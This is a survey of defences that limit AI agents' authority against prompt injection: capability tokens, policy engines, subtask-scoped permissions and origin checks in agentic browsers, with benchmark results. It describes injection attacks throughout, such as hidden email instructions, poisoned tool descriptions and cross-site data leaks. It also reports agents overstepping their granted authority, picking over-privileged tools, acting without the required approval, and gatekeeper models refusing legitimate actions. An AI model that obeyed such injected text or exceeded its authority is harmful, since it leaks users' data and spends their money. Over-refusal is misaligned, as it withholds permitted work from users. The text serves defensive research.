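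Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another collection of prompt-injection attacks:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Change in tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | −5.9 points |

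Some of the remaining attacks only changed what the agent told the user, which no check on tool calls can prevent. Others used an argument the policy didn't protect or a data field that nobody had labelled. Issuing and checking a token each took less than 0.1 milliseconds, so speed is not an obstacle to using them.

The researchers wrote the policies by hand after reading the benchmark's tools and user tasks, and ran each condition once. The results also don't separate the effect of the tokens from that of the policy engine. The engine probably accounts for most of the combined effect, because it checks every call and its arguments before a token exists.

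Delegation is less flexible than with macaroons. A sub-agent's token can have a shorter life, fewer uses and less room for further delegation, but it must keep the parent's action and resource, so an agent with access to a folder can't limit a sub-agent to a single file in it. The token also doesn't record the approved arguments, and the gateway doesn't check where arguments came from. A sub-agent with a delegated payment token might therefore be able to choose a new recipient.

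The trust score could also let an attacker who can't steal money stop an agent from paying bills by provoking one refused call. Each refused call cuts the score by 30%, and each normal call closes 1% of the gap to a perfect score. The example payment policy requires a score of 0.8, which is also the default starting score. One refusal lowers it to 0.56, and the agent would then need 79 normal calls in a row before it could pay anyone again.

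### PORTICO: ending a permission with its subtask

A time limit is a crude way to end a permission, because it may run out too early or last long after the work is done. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, presents PORTICO, a monitor for coding agents that withdraws a permission when the subtask that justified it ends. In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`:

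1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test and the command that runs the test.
2. It requests the second file. A contract written for the task allows this, so the monitor issues handles for reading and editing it.
3. The agent makes the change, and the monitor runs the tests.
4. When the tests pass, the monitor cancels the handles and refuses any later attempt to use them.

Throughout the task, the monitor refuses requests for an unrelated file of packaging notes. The agent can't extend a permission by claiming it still has work to do. Only events the monitor trusts, such as test results, workflow changes or a person's approval, can close a permission or justify a new one.

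Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions but never withdrew them. PORTICO blocked all ten attempts to reread a file after the subtask had ended, while the other version allowed all ten. This result follows almost directly from the design, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how often agents misuse old permissions.

In 42 further runs on real software projects, agents using PORTICO completed 31 tasks, compared with 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts withdrew a permission too early or gave the agent no way to get it back, and some agents didn't ask for it again. Neither version broke the contract, so these runs don't show a benefit from withdrawing permissions.

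### Gaps between the check and the action

A permission can be valid when a monitor checks it and invalid by the time the action happens. Rashidi cites a since-patched flaw in early versions of Claude Code that let an untrusted project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project. PORTICO could have a similar problem if a subtask ended while an approved edit was still waiting to run. Its tests avoided this because they processed one request at a time. A system that processes several at once would have to recheck the handle immediately before the edit.

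The gap can last for weeks with a remote server, which its publisher can replace at any time. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a lease, a short-lived token that is valid only for a particular program on the server. Before a risky call, a verifier examines evidence of what the server is running, such as a hardware report. If the program is acceptable, an issuer creates a lease that names it and limits the tool, the arguments and any other services it may contact. A gate on the server's side checks the lease, the sender's key and the age of the evidence just before the tool runs.

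In simulated attacks that changed the server between check and use, limiting the evidence's age to 50 milliseconds blocked every attempt. A limit of 500 milliseconds blocked 60%, and a limit of five seconds blocked none. The figures depend on how quickly the simulated attacker acts, but they show why a check made only at connection offers little protection later.

Ding and colleagues also tested six kinds of misuse, such as calling the wrong tool or reusing a permission in a later step. OAuth alone stopped none of them, short-lived capabilities without evidence about the program stopped four, and the full system stopped all six. The full system raised the 95th-percentile response time for normal calls from 12.2 to 15.3 milliseconds. These tests used simulated evidence, so real hardware reports would probably add more delay.

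The design assumes that an attacker can't control or bypass the gate. That is reasonable for an honest company worried that someone has broken into one of its tools. But a malicious publisher who runs both the tool and the gate could ignore the lease, unless the hardware report also covers the gate.

### Stolen and replayed tokens

Macaroons and ordinary OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Systems usually protect such a token by tying it to a private key and requiring the sender to sign each request with that key. When Ding and colleagues removed this check, 20 of 190 attacks succeeded, all by replaying a token or using another client's lease. *EPOP* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, would extend this kind of protection to MCP and other protocols. Tying tokens to keys doesn't help if a hijacked agent can still use its own key.

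Chains of public-key signatures have a further weakness, because the recipient may need every parent token to prove that its own is genuine. Neil (2026), a participant on the IETF's OAuth mailing list, asked what would stop an agent at the end of Niyikiza's chain from presenting one of the broader parent tokens instead. Macaroons avoid this problem because the recipient never sees the parent token's signature and so can't use the parent. For signed chains, *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization*, a draft by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), suggests tying every token to its holder's key, so that a copied parent token is useless without the private key it is tied to.

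### Revocation across organisations

PORTICO can withdraw a handle easily because the handle is an entry in its own table. A signed token may already have passed through several companies, and a service that checks it offline can't detect that the issuer has cancelled it. Birgisson and colleagues suggest giving tokens very short lives, or adding a caveat that requires fresh proof from a revocation service. A five-minute token limits misuse to five minutes but must be renewed constantly. Requiring fresh proof can stop misuse sooner but depends on a service staying online, as the revocation checks in MCPS do.

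Cancelling a parent token should also cancel every token derived from it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which an operator shuts down a supervisor agent but its sub-agents keep running unseen. AgentCap can handle this within one organisation, because its gateway checks every token in the chain for revocation. Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately run agents and servers to future work.

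### Servers that do not understand the tokens

A caveat has no effect unless the receiving service enforces it, and most existing services expect ordinary OAuth tokens. To work with these services, a gateway can keep the OAuth token and give agents narrower ones. AgentCap's gateway checks tokens without any change to the tool servers behind it. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), another IETF draft, also hides OAuth tokens from agents and requires no change to existing authorization servers.

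These gateways restrain a hijacked agent but not a malicious tool server. The last step of the macaroon example would restrain the server too, because it gives the mail tool only a narrow token. But MCP forbids clients from sending a server any token that the server's own authorization server didn't issue. The rule prevents servers from misusing tokens meant for other services, yet it also appears to forbid giving a third-party mail tool a narrow token from the mail provider. The host would have to use the provider's own MCP server, if there is one, or let the tool keep its own broad token.

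## Deciding how much authority a task needs

A capability or a short-lived token can limit an agent to one file or one payment, but someone still has to decide which file or payment. With consent prompts, the user decides each time. A host that removes the prompts has to get that decision from another source.

### Who can decide

Users make some of these decisions through ordinary actions, such as choosing a file in a picker. Roesner and colleagues took this approach with apps. It works when the user knows at the start what the task will need.

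An administrator can set rules for a whole organisation. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system in which each rule specifies a pattern of data flow and whether the host should allow it, block it or ask the user. Administrators can't foresee every employee's request, so their rules work better as outer limits on authority than as a way to decide how much a particular task needs.

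AgentBound requires a tool's developer to list the access the tool needs in a manifest. But the manifest has to cover everything the tool might do, so a mail tool's manifest must include permission to send email even when the user only wants a summary.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent has no developer who could write a policy for its task, only a user who may know little about security. Many designs therefore have a model read the user's request and write the policy.

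Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposals that let permissions differ from user to user. They sorted them by how the user states a policy, how the system turns that into internal rules, and how it enforces them:

| Stage | Main options, from least user control to most |
|---|---|
| Stating the policy | Nothing; plain language; security labels; a fixed list of choices; structured rules; any program |
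| Deriving the rules | A model predicts them; a model translates the user's policy; ordinary code translates it; the system uses it as written |
| Enforcing them | The agent's goodwill; the tool provider; a model; ordinary code; the user, case by case |

Twelve of the proposals try to spare the user effort, eleven define their rules formally, and twelve enforce their rules without relying on a model's judgement, but none does all three. Five, including ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, predict a policy instead of asking the user for one.

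Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and found that most either constantly asked for approval or left the decision to a model the user couldn't control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action a permission covered. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even though the user had set that action to "Needs approval". OpenAI's Codex had a clear switch for its automatic reviewer, but the switch applied to every tool in the session.

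Companies have since moved further towards automatic review. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Progent: a model drafts the rules and a solver checks them

Progent, a system from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool, under conditions on its arguments. If a user wants a summary of the last 20 emails posted to their own Slack account, the rules might be:

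```
allow read_emails     when recent == 20
allow send_slack_msg  when to == "alice"
```

Progent refuses any call that matches no rule. If one of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the attack fails because no rule allows `send_email`. The agent is told why the call was refused and can carry on with the task.

Writing such rules is harder when the user only says "do what this email asks". Progent then builds the policy as the agent works:

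1. A model drafts the first policy from the request and the tool definitions. Here it allows only a search for the email.
2. After each tool call, a model judges whether the policy may need to change. It sees the call but not the result, so hostile text in the result can't affect this judgement.
3. If a change may be necessary, a model reads the result and proposes new rules.
4. A solver, which is a program that decides logical formulas, compares the old policy *P* with the new policy *P*′.

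If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, Progent applies the new policy automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval. In the example, the email asks for a summary on Slack, so the model proposes adding the mail-reading and Slack tools, and Progent asks for approval. When the agent later learns the user's Slack name, Progent restricts messages to that name without asking.

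With GPT-4o, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. But every widening of the policy was approved automatically in these runs, so the solver did not contribute to the reductions. Most of the improvement came from the policies the model drafted, and keeping the first policy unchanged still lowered the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

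Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo widened the policy, so a person would have had few requests to review. No attack succeeded with human review, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never approve a malicious address, which is a generous assumption about ordinary users.

Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. This is a bigger problem in MCP, where an attacker can publish a tool and choose its name. Like CaMeL and FIDES, Progent trusts tool definitions, so a poisoned definition could influence its first policy.

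### Too much authority and too little

A policy that grants too little authority makes the task fail or sends the user another prompt, but an attacker can use any authority beyond what the task needs. Ordinary attack tests can miss this excess authority, because an agent that ignores an injected instruction never attempts the call that the policy should have blocked.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measured both errors on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Ajar replays a correct solution to each task, stops at each step and asks the defence whether it would allow various other calls. It generated 10,471 such tests. Its measure of surplus authority is

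(total weight of the unneeded calls that the defence allows) ÷ (total weight of all unneeded calls tested).

The weight is 1 for a harmless read of the user's own data and rises to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. A second measure is the share of required calls that the defence allows.

In one task, the agent has to change a standing order to 1,200 after a landlord's notice raises the rent. Progent allowed the correct change but would also have allowed a change to 0.01. CaMeL refused the correct change. Permission Assistant, a model that predicts what the user would decide about each call, got every version right. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*.

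The table shows results across all tasks, with Claude Sonnet 5 making the policy decisions. In the AC4A system, a model writes one access policy per task.

| Defence | Surplus left open | Required calls allowed | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
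| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 30.1% | not measured | 92.4% | 89.0% |

The first four surplus figures are too close to rank because their margins of error overlap. Progent stands out because it didn't prevent any tasks from being completed. Auto mode left far more surplus authority, nearly as much as a list of each task's tools with no limits on their arguments (35.5%). That comparison is a little unfair to auto mode, which is designed to block dangerous actions, not every unnecessary one. Ajar is strict and counts an unneeded look at the account balance as surplus. AgentDojo's own checks confirmed only 27% of its labels.

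One of the two errors can also lead to the other. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that most of them sometimes chose a more powerful tool than the task required, and did so much more often after a tool had failed. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that telling agents how much privilege each tool carries reduced this behaviour, but often only delayed it. A policy that wrongly refuses a less powerful tool may therefore push the agent towards a more powerful one.

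Models that act as gatekeepers can be too strict as well as too lax. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), models deciding whether to go ahead with risky-looking actions at work wrongly refused 471 times and wrongly went ahead 15 times.

### Writing a policy after reading hostile text

Progent's third step is its weakest, because a model rewrites the rules after reading text that an attacker may have written. Shi and colleagues tested this step with three attacks aimed at the policy. One added a reminder to "update the policy accordingly", and another used an automated tool to search for effective wording. The attack success rate rose only marginally, even though every widening of the policy was approved in the test. The result is encouraging, but three attacks are a small sample.

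*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results could lead Progent to relax its own rules. The solver in the current version partly addresses this objection by catching every relaxation, but it can't determine whether a relaxation is justified. In the Slack example, an email gave the agent a legitimate reason to ask for new tools. If an attacker had written that email, the request for approval would look much the same.

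Automatic narrowing carries a smaller risk. Suppose the policy lets the agent message anyone on Slack until the agent learns the right name. Hostile text could persuade the model to limit messages to the attacker's account, and the solver would accept the change because it only removes permissions. The attacker gains no new power, but the user's message no longer gets through. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a related failure in a system that learns rules from past attacks. The researchers couldn't plant instructions in the rules directly, but a genuine attack led the system to write an overly broad rule.

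*ActGov* (2026) keeps the model further from live decisions. The model proposes rules based on tool specifications, harmless runs and past attacks. The harmless runs help reveal rules that are too strict. A solver must confirm that the new rules preserve certain fixed security properties before they take effect.

### Writing the policy from the request alone

A host can avoid hostile text altogether by finishing the policy before the agent reads anything untrusted. Conseca, from Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, gives the policy-writing model only the request, the tool documentation and facts that the developer has chosen to trust, such as the user's contacts and file names. For the request "Get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent", it produced these rules:

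- The agent may send email only from Alice's account, to addresses at work.com, with "urgent" in the subject.
- The agent may not delete email.

Ordinary code enforces the rules. In a small test, an agent with Conseca completed an average of 12 of 20 tasks, compared with 14 for an unrestricted agent. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email asking the agent to forward security reports to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in urgent emails.

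Rules can be wrong even when no hostile text influenced them. Conseca's published rule for recipients looks for "@work.com" anywhere in the address, so it would also accept `eve@work.com.example.net`. Models often make rules too broad by leaving out a condition. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), an unaided model dropped the condition from 60% of the policies that depended on ownership. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) also sets the policy before an attack begins. When a model chose the policy, adaptive attacks still succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios, presumably because that policy already allowed the attacker's action.

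As with CaMeL's fixed plans, the main problem arises when the agent learns only partway through a task what it needs. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user asking an agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. If the policy isn't broad enough to cover whatever tasks the email might contain, the request fails.

Sharma and colleagues found that a policy written only once can grant too much authority or too little. When they stopped Progent from updating its first policy, it still allowed 88.8% of the required calls, but surplus authority rose from 10.3% to 16.0%. AC4A, which also writes its policy once from the request and the tool definitions, granted too little, and task completion fell by 35 percentage points.

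### What still needs a person

A person still seems necessary when something the agent read requires the task to grow beyond the original request. The agent's evidence that it needs wider permission comes through the same channel an attacker would use, and only the user knows whether they want the change.

Models also struggle to judge how far a user's consent extends. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results, so injected text can't reach it directly. In Anthropic's early tests, it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent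 overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Asking people to write their own rules in advance to reduce prompts worked badly in the one direct comparison. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action, another reviewed only those a model had flagged, and the third set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

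| | Approve every action | Model flags some | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |

People in the third group chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. The participants had nothing at stake and may have welcomed some of the extra actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Still, the study gives little reason to expect user-written rules to replace prompts.

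Other proposals try to ask the user for approval only when it is needed. Progent can automatically approve a wider policy for tools that read only trusted local data and ask the user about the rest. An organisation can add fixed rules that neither the model nor the user can override. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer alternative, and the user takes over approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

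The remaining prompts can also be more specific. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether an action matched their request, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. In the Slack example, a prompt could show that the request for a summary on Slack came from an email, and let the user allow one message to their own account. A token could then grant only that permission.

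Users also need a way to change or revoke permissions they have already granted. Only six of the 21 proposals in Michael and Roesner's survey clearly provide one. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, an old session kept its access to a folder when the user reopened the session, and the researchers found no setting in the app to revoke that access.

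## Browser security as a model for agent applications

Browsers solved a similar problem without asking users to write policies. They run a website's code as soon as someone visits, which is reasonably safe because the browser limits what every page can do, whoever wrote it.

### How a browser contains a hostile page

The central rule is the same-origin policy, which lets a script read another page's data only if both pages have the same origin. Their scheme, host and port must all match, so even the http and https versions of one page have different origins (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*). If a user has a bank's site and an attacker's site open in two tabs, the attacker's script can't read the bank balance.

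The same-origin policy lets a page load scripts from other companies, such as advertisers, and these run with the page's own origin and full access to its contents. A page can also send certain requests to other sites, although it can't read the replies. Attackers used this for cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page submits a form to the user's bank and the browser attaches the cookie that shows the user is logged in. Sites now block most of these attacks with secret values in their forms and cookie settings that stop the browser from attaching cookies to such requests.

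None of this helps if a page can take over the browser itself. Early browsers ran every page in one process, so a memory bug could expose all the open sites. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes how browser makers moved to a process for each tab and then towards site isolation, which gives each site its own process, even when it is embedded in another site's page. In Chrome, the processes that run page code also have almost no direct access to the computer. To open a file or use the network, they must send a request to a more privileged process, the broker, which checks it.

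A site can add its own restrictions by sending a content security policy with the page. The policy lists where the page may load scripts from and which addresses those scripts may contact, and the browser blocks everything else. The browser also ties each permission to an origin, so a user who lets a video-calling site use the camera hasn't given any other site access to it.

### Tool servers in the place of sites

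Most of these parts have an equivalent in an agent host:

| Browser | Agent host | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A remote server's address, or a local server's signed package | A local program has no web address |
| Same-origin policy | One server's data can't reach another without permission | Users often want data to move between servers |
| A process for each site | A sandbox for each server | The host can't sandbox a remote server |
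| Broker | The host opens files and connections on the server's behalf | Existing servers expect to do this themselves |
| Content security policy | A list of addresses the server may contact | A malicious publisher would write its own list |
| Permission for one origin | A folder or account granted to one server | A remote server can keep whatever it receives |

The content security policy is a weaker model for agent applications than it looks. An honest site writes one to protect its visitors from code that someone else has injected, but a tool server's list has to protect the user from the server that wrote it. AgentBound's manifests have the same weakness.

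In *Agent Guardrails and Controls*, a January 2026 post for the open-source agent goose, Carpene and Rosenzweig instead compare the model to an untrusted web page, the agent program to the browser, and tool servers to the web servers that the page tries to reach. A poisoned email that gets the model to run a command is then like a hostile page that gets the browser to submit a form to a bank.

Their defence follows cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), a system through which a web server can tell browsers which other origins may read its replies or send it certain kinds of request. In the email example, it would work like this:

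1. The user asks for a summary of their email, and the host records that the model has called `read_email`.
2. The email's text enters the context, including a hidden instruction to run a command.
3. The model requests the command. The host sees that a tool has returned data since the user last spoke, so it treats the request as coming from another origin.
4. The host checks whether its rules allow `read_email` to lead to this command. If they don't, it stops or asks the user.
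5. The record is cleared when the user next writes.

A malicious instruction in an old tool result could also take effect after the user's next message. Carpene and Rosenzweig therefore propose deleting all tool results from the context between the user's turns, which means the agent sometimes has to fetch the same data again. They acknowledge that an attack could still succeed if the model repeats the instruction in its reply, because the host keeps replies.

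The post overstates what CORS does for browsers. A hostile page can still submit an ordinary form to another site without the check CORS requires for more unusual requests, so sites also need the cookie settings and secret form values. This doesn't undermine the proposal, because an agent host can check every tool call. But the post says little about who would write the rules in step 4, and it reports no tests.

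### One context for every server

The browser analogy fails inside the model because an agent usually puts text from all its servers into one context, whereas a browser can keep two sites' data in separate processes. Browsers enforce the same-origin policy by checking the origin of the code making a request, but an agent's host can't determine which server's text led the model to make one.

A cautious host could hold all five responsible. Trail of Bits, a security company that attacked several unnamed products, proposes such a rule in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. An agent that has read nothing from outside may send requests anywhere. Once it has read from one origin, it may send requests only to that origin, and after reading from two or more, it may send none. A web search counts as several origins, so the agent can search only at the start.

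This would stop most leaks between sites, but also much of what people want agents to do, such as reading a recipe on one site and filling a shopping basket on another. In a browser, the user moves the information by copying and pasting, which the same-origin policy allows because a person chose to do it. With an agent, the user sets the task, but software selects what to copy and where to put it.

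Origins also don't show who wrote the text on a page. Trail of Bits sent a user a malicious Instagram message, and when the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent leaked contact names and message snippets. The hostile text and the private data both came from Instagram, so checking the origin could not separate them. A mailbox has the same problem because it holds strangers' messages and private ones under one origin.

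Advertising scripts make this worse on ordinary web pages. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) recorded which script had created or changed each element on 1,270 popular pages. A browser that went by origin alone would attribute 58.7% of the third-party elements to the site itself. That does little harm when only people read the page, because text can't send a request, but an agent that reads the text and obeys it can send one.

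### What agentic browsers let a page reach

Browsers with built-in agents are a good test of these ideas because the agent works on top of a program that already enforces the same-origin policy. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven of them in January and February 2026, using small, purpose-built websites. They asked each agent to summarise pages, find information in embedded frames and other tabs, and type into forms. They also tried a very simple injection, in which the user told the agent to do what the page instructed.

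| Agent | Reads frames from other origins | Reads masked passwords | Types into pages | Followed the page's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes, if logged in | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes, in one mode | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | No | With permission | With permission |
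| Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The full attack worked only on Atlas in Agent Mode. The agent copied text from an embedded frame into a form on the surrounding page, which had a different origin, and also copied text from the page into the frame. The second direction is more worrying in practice, because many pages with private data carry advertisements in frames, while most sites with private data block other sites from embedding them.

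Claude for Chrome, Chrome with Gemini and Comet had the access needed for the same attack, but their models refused the simple injection. Users of these products were therefore protected from one site stealing another's data only as long as the model kept refusing. Firefox was much stricter, giving its agent a page's text only when the user pressed a "Summarize page" button and leaving out all embedded frames. These restrictions make the agent safer but leave it unable to do much.

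Roesner and Kohlbrenner couldn't always tell whether an agent was unable to do something or was refusing to do it. They reported their results to the vendors, and OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete injection attack. They recommend avoiding agentic browsers for now.

Wang and colleagues measured how often leaks happen with more realistic injections. In each run, an agent first handled private information on one of ten kinds of page, such as a bank or pharmacy account. The user then gave it a harmless task on a second page, which imitated X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit or Google Forms and contained an attacker's instruction to disclose the information. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

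Atlas with GPT-5.5 leaked private data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 92 of 150. BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, leaked in 3% to 42% of runs with GPT-5.4 when the second page imitated Reddit, depending on the kind of private data. When the page imitated Google Forms, it leaked in 81% to 100% of runs, probably because forms give the agent a plausible reason to enter personal details. These rates are far higher than in Anthropic's August 2026 tests, which used different models, tasks and attacks, so low injection rates in one product shouldn't reassure users of another.

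Wang and colleagues also report leaks without any attacker. When a user asked BrowserOS to summarise a page and write the summary into a text box on it, the agent included data from an embedded frame every time. The user had asked for a summary of the whole page, though, so the agent was partly following instructions. They observed no leaks with separate pages and no injection.

### SOPGuard: an origin check before each write

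Wang and colleagues then added an origin check to BrowserOS. Their system, SOPGuard, is a form of information-flow control that uses origins as labels:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new, such as a summary, the model identifies which stored items it used. The new text gets all their origins.
3. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's origins with the page's. If any differ, it names both sites and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer.

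Giving every output the origins of everything in the context would avoid relying on the model in step 2, but it would over-taint the outputs. The model usually chose the right origins. With GPT-5.4, the overlap between the predicted and correct sets of origins averaged at least 0.955, where 1 is a perfect match.

SOPGuard reduced the leak rate to zero in the main tests, assuming that users refuse the transfers it flags. It added 2% to 6% to running time and had no measurable effect on task completion. A prompt that names two sites is easier to judge than a shell command, but users who often move data between sites will see many such prompts.

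An attacker can also try to mislead the model in step 2, so that stolen text appears to come only from the page receiving it. Such attacks raised the leak rate slightly. SOPGuard checks text the agent writes into pages, so it may miss data that leaks in other ways. Trail of Bits got agents to leak data by opening web addresses that contained it. In one case, the data was in a made-up subdomain of Wikipedia, which an eavesdropper could read from unencrypted traffic.

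### Chrome's origin sets and action critic

Google's design for Chrome limits which sites an agent can use during a task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, gives the example of collecting ingredients on one site and filling a shopping cart on another. Such a task passes through several checks:

1. The planning model reads the recipe and proposes opening a supermarket's site.
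2. A separate gating function decides whether that site is relevant to the task. It doesn't see web content. Chrome keeps one set of origins the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type, and it hides frames from any other origin.
3. For each action, a second model called the User Alignment Critic judges whether it serves the user's goal. The critic sees a description of the action but not the page, and it can veto the action and send the planner back to try again.
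4. If the planner writes a web address itself, ordinary code allows only known public addresses, because a made-up one could carry private data.
5. Chrome asks the user before the agent visits a banking or medical site or signs in with a saved password. The agent should also pause before a purchase or a message.

If an instruction hidden in the recipe tells the agent to open the user's mailbox, the gating function should block access because email is unrelated to the shopping. Origin sets suit agents better than a strict same-origin policy because they allow transfers between the sites a task needs. However, they allow any transfer from a readable site to a writable one within that group. If the user asks the agent to read an email and post an update on a forum, both sites are relevant, so only the critic and the user can stop a hidden instruction from making the agent leak email content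 to the forum.

The boundary also depends on a model's assessment of what is relevant. Keeping web content away from the gating function and critic protects them from direct injection, but a hijacked planner still writes the proposals they evaluate. Iqbal also points out that Chrome can hide an advertiser's frame but not text that the advertiser's script writes directly into the page, because that text has the site's own origin.

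Parker gives no figures for how many attacks the design stops. The first release was simpler than this design and had only the set of origins where the agent could both read and write. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome with Gemini a month or two later, it still read frames from other origins, but they mostly had it summarise pages rather than carry out tasks.

### ceLLMate: rules for web requests

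An origin is a coarse unit, because a user may want an agent to view a shopping cart but not place an order on the same site. A rule about clicks would be hard to write, since the same click can do different things on different pages. It would also be easy to get around. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) stopped an agent from opening Hacker News directly, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

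Their system, ceLLMate, instead checks the requests that the browser sends to websites. However the agent reaches the order button, placing the order sends the same kind of request. For a user who wants a coffee maker from Amazon for at most $50, the process would be:

1. Amazon publishes an "agent sitemap" that translates requests into actions. For example, it states that a certain request to the checkout address means `PlaceOrder`.
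2. Amazon or a trusted third party also publishes a set of possible rules, including one that allows orders up to a chosen amount.
3. A model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the rules, but no web pages. It selects the fewest rules that will do and fills in the limit of $50. The user confirms the selection once.
4. A browser extension intercepts each request from the agent's session and looks it up. For an order, it reads the total from the checkout page and blocks the request if the total is too high. It also blocks requests to unrelated sites.

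A hijacked agent could still place two orders for $49, so ceLLMate can count requests and allow only one.

Recent models chose the right rules for at least 94% of tasks in each of three categories of website. They did worse on details such as price limits. In retail tasks with such details, they got both the rules and the details right 81% to 97% of the time. To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab, a site for software projects. The scripts tried, for example, to delete projects, steal access tokens and add an attacker's login key. ceLLMate blocked all 12 and made page loading 7% to 15% slower.

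The user's tasks in this test only required reading and writing GitLab issues, and each attack needed an action that the rules for those tasks didn't allow. The result shows that the filter works, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker could do harm within the rules. An agent with permission to comment on an issue can still post a secret in the comment. ceLLMate also doesn't check WebSockets, a type of connection many sites use for live updates.

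The sitemap gives each action on a website a name, which MCP tools already have. Meng and colleagues argue that their approach is more practical than waiting for websites to offer MCP servers, but sites would still have to publish and maintain the sitemaps. The researchers built the GitLab sitemap, which has 51 entries, by hand. They expect site operators to cooperate in order to protect their own users, a motive that the operator of a malicious tool server doesn't have.

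### WebMCP-Phalanx: tools inside a web page

WebMCP, a draft from the web standards body W3C, would let a page offer tools to an agent in the browser. A shop could register a `checkout` tool so the agent wouldn't have to find the right buttons. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same-origin policy gives little protection here. An advertising script runs with the shop's origin, so it can register its own tools and remove or replace the shop's.

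WebMCP-Phalanx adds two layers of defence:

1. When a script registers a tool, the browser gives it an unforgeable handle, which is a capability. Only a script with that handle can change or remove the tool.
2. The browser labels each tool according to who holds its handle, what the tool claims to do and what it has been seen doing. If a tool marked as read-only sends data over the network, its label drops to untrusted.
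3. A quarantined model that can't call tools reads each tool's description and looks for hidden instructions. It does the same with the values the tool returns.
4. A privileged model receives whatever passes and carries out the task.

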